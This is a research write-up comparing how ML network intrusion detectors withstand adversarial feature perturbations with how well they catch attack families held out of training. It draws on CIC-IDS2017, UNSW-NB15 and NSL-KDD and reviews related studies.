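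Robustness to perturbations depends on how far known attacks lie from the detector's decision boundary. The detector catches a new attack family only if that family's flows fall on the attack side, and the training data contain no examples of the family to help place the boundary.

A detector can even rate a new attack family as safer than normal traffic. In *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026) trained a multilayer perceptron without examples of Heartbleed, an attack that reads a server's memory through a flaw in encryption software. The model's AUROC on Heartbleed was 0.072, which means it rated a random benign flow as more suspicious than a random Heartbleed flow about 93% of the time.

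### Zaro's comparison

Zaro originally planned to use perturbed and mixed attacks as the test set of "new" attacks, and held out some real families only as a sanity check. The detectors performed adequately on the altered attacks but missed most flows from several of the held-out families, so Zaro made this difference the subject of the study.

The data came from the corrected release of CIC-IDS2017. Zaro removed duplicates and a few flows with conflicting labels, which left 1,715,197 flows. Six attack families were large enough to test, but infiltration (36 flows) and Heartbleed (11 flows) were too small.

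Zaro trained a random forest, XGBoost, a one-dimensional convolutional network (1D-CNN) and the FT-Transformer, a transformer that treats each feature of a flow as a separate element. The data split, the sample and the models' starting weights varied across five random seeds. The alert threshold was always set to give a false-positive rate of about 1%.

For the perturbation tests, Zaro let the attacker change 42 of the 82 features, mainly the sizes, counts and timing of forward packets. Server replies and TCP flags stayed fixed. The attacks included FGSM, PGD and SimBA, which changes one feature at a time and keeps each change that lowers the detector's score. Another attack designed for decision trees tried values on either side of each split threshold. In raw units, ε = 0.2 roughly doubles a typical feature and ε = 0.5 multiplies it by about five.

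Zaro left each of the six attack families out of training in turn, reset the threshold each time, and tested whether the detector caught the missing family. The table gives detection rates under the most damaging attack at each budget.

| Model | Known attacks, unaltered | Perturbed, ε up to 0.2 | Perturbed, ε = 0.5 | Held-out families, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 76.2% |
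| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 40.2% |
| 1D-CNN | 99.9% | 90.9% | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 66.7% | 22.8% |

At perturbation budgets up to 0.2, robustness exceeded detection of new attack families by 24 to 72 percentage points, and it was higher for every model in every seed. Robustness was also a poor guide to which models detected new families best. XGBoost withstood perturbations as well as the random forest but caught about half as many flows from new families.

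The gap depends partly on how the results are averaged. The robustness scores pool all flows, so the large flooding families dominate them, while the last column is an average that gives each family equal weight. Weighting the held-out results by number of flows instead shrinks the gap to between 15 and 57 points.

The 1D-CNN's gap also depends on the perturbation budget. At ε = 0.5, its detection of perturbed attacks fell to 18.7%, below its average on new families. Random changes of the same size left detection at 96.7%, so the drop came from the direction of the change. At ε = 0.2, SimBA lowered the 1D-CNN's detection to 90.9%, while PGD lowered it only to 97.0% despite having full access to the model. PGD was therefore probably not well tuned, and a stronger attack might reduce the neural networks' robustness scores further.

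### Results by family and by seed

The averages hide large differences between families.

| Held-out family | Test flows per seed | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 5,000 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed denial of service | 5,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Port scanning | 2,309 | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
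| Password guessing | 2,080 | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 221 | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attacks | 32 | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |

Every model caught distributed denial of service when it was absent from training, probably because the training data still included ordinary denial of service, which is similar. But the neural networks missed about 96% of ordinary denial-of-service flows after training on the distributed kind. Ordinary denial of service covers several tools, some of them slow, so a model trained on it may learn a more general pattern.

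Results for the same family also varied greatly between seeds. The FT-Transformer detected 88.2% of unseen botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. The random forest detected over 80% of unseen port scans with two seeds and about 25% with the other three. Whether a detector catches a new family can therefore depend on which flows enter its training sample, so the result of a single run may be due to chance.

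### Checks on the robustness scores

The tree ensembles might have seemed robust only because the attacks were weak. To check this, Zaro formulated evasion as an exact optimisation problem, whose solver can prove that no permitted change to a flow gets it past the detector. At ε = 0.2, the solver certified at least 99.8% of the sampled flows for the random forest and 100.0% for XGBoost. These figures are slightly above the 99.7% in the table, so the two tests must have counted flows differently, but both show that the trees are very robust under these constraints.

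By contrast, the accuracy of the random forest that Raj and colleagues tested collapsed at ε = 0.01. Their forest could use timestamps, which Zaro had removed, and their attacks could change more of the features. Zaro suggests that the trees in the newer study rely on server replies and flags, which the attacker could not alter, but did not test this. If so, the models were robust partly because the test limited what the attacker could change.

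Zaro also checked eight arithmetic identities in the flow records, such as bytes per second equalling total bytes divided by duration. All clean test flows satisfied them. On average across the identities, 74% to 93% of altered flows broke an identity that involved a changed feature, even though Zaro had rounded whole-number features and kept minimums below means and maximums. When Zaro recalculated the dependent features after every step, robustness at ε up to 0.2 was 93.2% or higher for every model, and the gap remained. The repaired records satisfy all eight identities, but real packets might still be unable to produce them.

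Another stand-in for new attacks gave similarly optimistic results. Zaro mixed pairs of flows from different families, taking between 30% and 70% of the values from one flow and the rest from the other. SMOTE is similar but combines flows from the same family. The models caught 94.8%, 93.4%, 90.8% and 70.6% of the mixtures, in the order of the table. A mixture lies between two known attacks, so a detector that recognises both will usually recognise the mixture too.

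### Later traffic and a second dataset

Zaro's main experiment split the data at random, which probably inflated the scores on known attacks but could not leak examples of a missing family into training.

Zaro also trained three of the models on the earliest 70% of each family and tested them on the latest 30%. Average detection of held-out families fell to 69.6% for the random forest, 37.2% for XGBoost and 18.2% for the 1D-CNN. Robustness also fell, most sharply for the 1D-CNN, which dropped to 80.3%, but it still exceeded held-out detection by 29 to 62 points. The false-positive rate rose from the intended 1% to about 1.5% on the later benign traffic, which would add about 5,000 false alerts a day on the first section's example network.

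On the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with three seeds, detection of held-out families averaged 83.3% for the random forest, 71.0% for XGBoost and 28.5% for the 1D-CNN. Robustness was above 96% for all three. XGBoost caught every unseen password-guessing flow in this dataset, compared with 4.2% in the 2017 data. Detection of the same family can therefore vary widely between datasets, so a per-family rate measured on one test network is a poor guide to the rate on another.

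### High AUROC, few detections

On the held-out families in CIC-IDS2017, the tree ensembles had an average AUROC of about 0.96, but a high AUROC did not always mean a high detection rate. XGBoost caught only 9.7% of port scans, although its AUROC for them was 0.949.

Suppose every unseen scan scores higher than 95% of benign flows but lower than the other 5%. The AUROC is 0.95, because a random scan outscores a random benign flow 95% of the time. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is higher than every scan's score, so the detector catches none of them. To catch them, an operator would have to accept alerts on 5% of benign flows, or about 50,000 false alerts a day on the example network.

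*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* withheld botnet and infiltration flows from training together. Neither its gradient-boosting model nor its random forest detected either family, and the random forest's AUROC of 0.431 was worse than guessing. Models that used only entropy features flagged 4% to 5% of benign flows and still caught no attacks. By contrast, Zaro's random forest caught 94% of unseen botnet flows. The two tests used different features, thresholds and releases of the data, and each had only about 200 botnet flows.

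### Detectors that learn only what is benign

Every attack family is new to an anomaly detector trained only on benign flows, so in principle its performance should not depend on which attacks researchers had examples of. Zaro tested an isolation forest and an autoencoder at the same 1% false-positive rate. On average, the isolation forest caught only 10.5% of attack flows and the autoencoder only 4.6%, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90 respectively.

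Benign traffic includes many unusual flows, such as those from large backups and faulty devices. An attack raises an alert only if it looks stranger than 99% of benign flows, and many attacks don't. A separate boundary for each service could help, since a flow that is ordinary for the whole network may be odd for one server. This may partly explain why IDSMorph caught every recorded red-team attack with hardly any false alarms.

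### Rejecting the unfamiliar

An open-set classifier learns the known classes but can also reject a flow that fits none of them. Zaro tried a simple version with the two tree ensembles, raising an alert when they predicted an attack class or predicted "benign" with low confidence.

Average detection of held-out families fell from 76.2% to 67.0% for the random forest and rose from 40.2% to 52.7% for XGBoost. Nearly all of XGBoost's gain came from the small and variable botnet family, where detection rose from 20.6% to 89.9%. Without that family, XGBoost's average rises by only about one percentage point.

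Wilkie and colleagues propose a method that uses known attacks in training but describes only benign traffic. A neural network places each flow on a sphere, and the distance d between two flows ranges from 0 to 1. Training minimises

average of d(benign, benign)² + average of (1 − d(benign, attack))²

which draws benign flows together and pushes known attacks to the opposite side. A new flow's score is its distance from the centre of the benign group. An ordinary classifier may call anything unlike the known attacks benign, while this model can flag a flow simply because it lies far from normal traffic.

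On Lycos2017, another corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, with Heartbleed and SQL injection held out of training, the method had to flag 0.73% of benign flows to catch 95% of Heartbleed flows, and 0.33% to catch 95% of SQL injection flows. At the same detection rate, the ordinary multilayer perceptron had to flag 99.4% for Heartbleed but only 0.55% for SQL injection, probably because its training data still included other web attacks.

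Heartbleed is therefore the harder test, and on it an autoencoder trained only on benign traffic did better than the new method, flagging just 0.08% of benign flows. The new method's advantage is that it did well on both attacks. But both attack classes contain very few examples, and Wilkie and colleagues set each threshold using the attack's own scores, which an operator facing a new attack would not have.

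### A study that caught most new classes

Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2021) reached a more hopeful result in *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection*. They held out each of the nine attack classes in UNSW-NB15 in turn and trained a multilayer perceptron and a random forest on the rest. They repeated the test on a version of the dataset with NetFlow features.

| Held-out class | Perceptron, original | Forest, original | Perceptron, NetFlow | Forest, NetFlow |
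|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers | 20.1% | 14.8% | 76.2% | 51.3% |
| Exploits | 90.3% | 94.4% | 81.5% | 59.3% |
| Average of all nine | 85.5% | 80.7% | 92.5% | 87.4% |

The false-positive rates ranged from 0.06% to 0.60%, so looser alerting cannot explain why these models did better than Zaro's. The models failed mainly on fuzzers, which send a program large amounts of random input to find flaws.

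The held-out classes probably resembled the attacks left in training. One commercial traffic generator produced every attack in UNSW-NB15, and Campos's models often labelled denial-of-service and shellcode flows as exploits. Removing the denial-of-service class may therefore leave similar flows in training under another name. Sarhan and colleagues removed addresses, ports and timestamps, but they do not list the time-to-live among the columns they dropped. A model that relies on the time-to-live could catch most new classes without learning how attacks behave.

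Sarhan and colleagues attribute the failures to how unusual each class is. For each held-out class, they calculated the Wasserstein distance (the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another) between each feature's training and test distributions, then averaged the distances across features. Most classes scored about 0.2, while in the original data fuzzers and exploits scored about 0.5 and "Generic" about 1.0.

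The distance predicts detection only loosely. Exploits and fuzzers had similar distances in the original data, yet the perceptron caught 90.3% of exploits and 20.1% of fuzzers. It also caught 95.9% of Generic, the most distant class, while the forest caught 59.1%. The distance partly reflects class size, because removing a large class changes the overall distribution more than removing a small one. Generic, exploits and fuzzers are the three largest attack classes in UNSW-NB15.

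### UNAD+ and its corrected errors

*UNAD+* (Alzubi and Stahl, 2026) uses a supervised random forest to refine the results of an ensemble of 100 anomaly detectors trained only on benign flows. Half of the detectors are isolation forests, and the other half measure whether a flow lies in a sparser region than its neighbours. Each detector's vote is weighted by its F1 score on validation data, so the ensemble needs some labelled attacks for tuning.

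On CIC-IDS2017, the anomaly ensemble caught 81.1% of attacks but flagged 11.34% of benign flows. After refinement, the published false-positive rate was 0.18%. On NSL-KDD, refinement lowered the false-positive rate from 6.37% to 2.77%. However, the forest used for refinement was trained on benign and attack flows that the ensemble had classified correctly. Selecting those flows requires the true labels, and the attack families in them were no longer absent from training.

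Another problem with the final scores is that Alzubi and Stahl tested the forest separately, on flows that the ensemble had got wrong. On NSL-KDD, the ensemble caught 92.80% of attacks, and the forest caught 89.67% of the remaining 7.20%. These results combine to give 99.26%, the recall published for the full system. The same calculation reproduces the system's published accuracy and false-positive rate on both datasets.

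The published results therefore match a system that keeps the ensemble's correct classifications and sends only the traffic it misclassified to the forest. An operator can't know which classifications are wrong, so no one could expect a false-positive rate of 0.18% in use. For CIC-IDS2017, the calculation gives a recall of 97.21%, which fits the published F1. The published recall of 99.21% is probably a misprint.

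Only the anomaly ensemble's own results are evidence about detecting attack families absent from training. The next table compares them with the results of the other tests, using the network from the first section, which carries about a million flows a day.

| Test | False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Unseen attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaro, supervised models | 1% | 10,000 | 22.8–76.2% |
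| Zaro, benign-only models | 1% | 10,000 | 4.6–10.5% |
| Sarhan and colleagues | 0.06–0.60% | 600–6,000 | 80.7–92.5% |
| Wilkie and colleagues, two small classes | about 0.5% | 5,000 | 95% |
| Alzubi and Stahl, CIC-IDS2017 | 11.34% | 113,000 | 81.1% |
| Alzubi and Stahl, NSL-KDD | 6.37% | 64,000 | 92.8% |

The datasets and attack families differ, so the table does not rank the methods, but it shows that much of a high detection rate can come from allowing more false alerts. Alzubi and Stahl's ensemble caught far more attacks than Zaro's benign-only models, but it raised about eleven times as many false alerts on similar data.

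### Effects of synthetic traffic and adversarial training

Zaro's models used neither adversarial training nor synthetic traffic, so the study does not measure how either affects the detection of new attack families.

Mu, Shi and Dogan (2026) provide some direct evidence on synthetic traffic in *A Novel Solution for Zero-Day Attack Detection in IDS using Self-Attention*. They removed the whole group of attacks that gain access to a machine from outside from NSL-KDD's training data. They withheld this group from the GANs as well as the detectors, so the synthetic flows could not leak information about it. They then added 20,000 synthetic probing flows and 10,000 flows from attacks that raise an account's privileges.

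The table gives recall on the attack group missing from training, at a 5% false-positive rate, for an ordinary Wasserstein GAN and for the variant that did best on average.

| Detector | No synthetic flows | Ordinary GAN | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 7.0% | 2.9% | 19.3% |
| Convolutional network | 29.5% | 24.3% | 36.4% |
| Feed-forward network | 14.4% | 30.0% | 13.0% |
| Decision tree | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
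| Support vector machine | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.5% |
| Average | 10.2% | 11.4% | 19.5% |

The best variant nearly doubled average recall, a larger gain than the 4.8% that Mu and colleagues reported for a different GAN across three datasets. But more than half of the gain came from the support vector machine, and the feed-forward network did slightly worse with synthetic flows than without them. The convolutional network, trained with another variant, had the highest single recall at 42.1%, but it still missed most of the attacks and flagged one benign flow in twenty.

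Mu and colleagues also measured how far the synthetic flows lay from real ones. The median distance to the nearest real flow was 0.15 for the ordinary GAN and 8.2 for the best variant, a very large distance given that every feature runs from −1 to 1. Across the four GANs they tested, average recall on the missing group rose with this distance.

Four GANs are too few for a firm conclusion, and Mu and colleagues measured the distances on generators for all five traffic classes. Still, the pattern fits the earlier suggestion that scattered records help by tightening the boundary around benign flows. The study did not include a control with random records, which would test this explanation.

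It is still unclear how adversarial training affects the detection of attack families absent from training. Zaro searched two literature databases and found no study that measured both robustness and detection of new families on the same models and data. Zaro names the effect of defences as the most useful question to study next.

Adversarial training could improve or worsen detection of attack families absent from training. It extends the region labelled as attack around each known family, which might then cover closely related families, such as denial of service and its distributed form. But if the larger region also includes more benign flows, the threshold must rise to keep the false-positive rate fixed, and the detector could then miss more flows from less similar families.

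Zaro's code is public, so other researchers could add adversarially trained copies of the two neural networks and repeat the comparison. Adversarially training the tree ensembles would be less informative, because they already detect 99.7% of perturbed attacks and have little room to improve.
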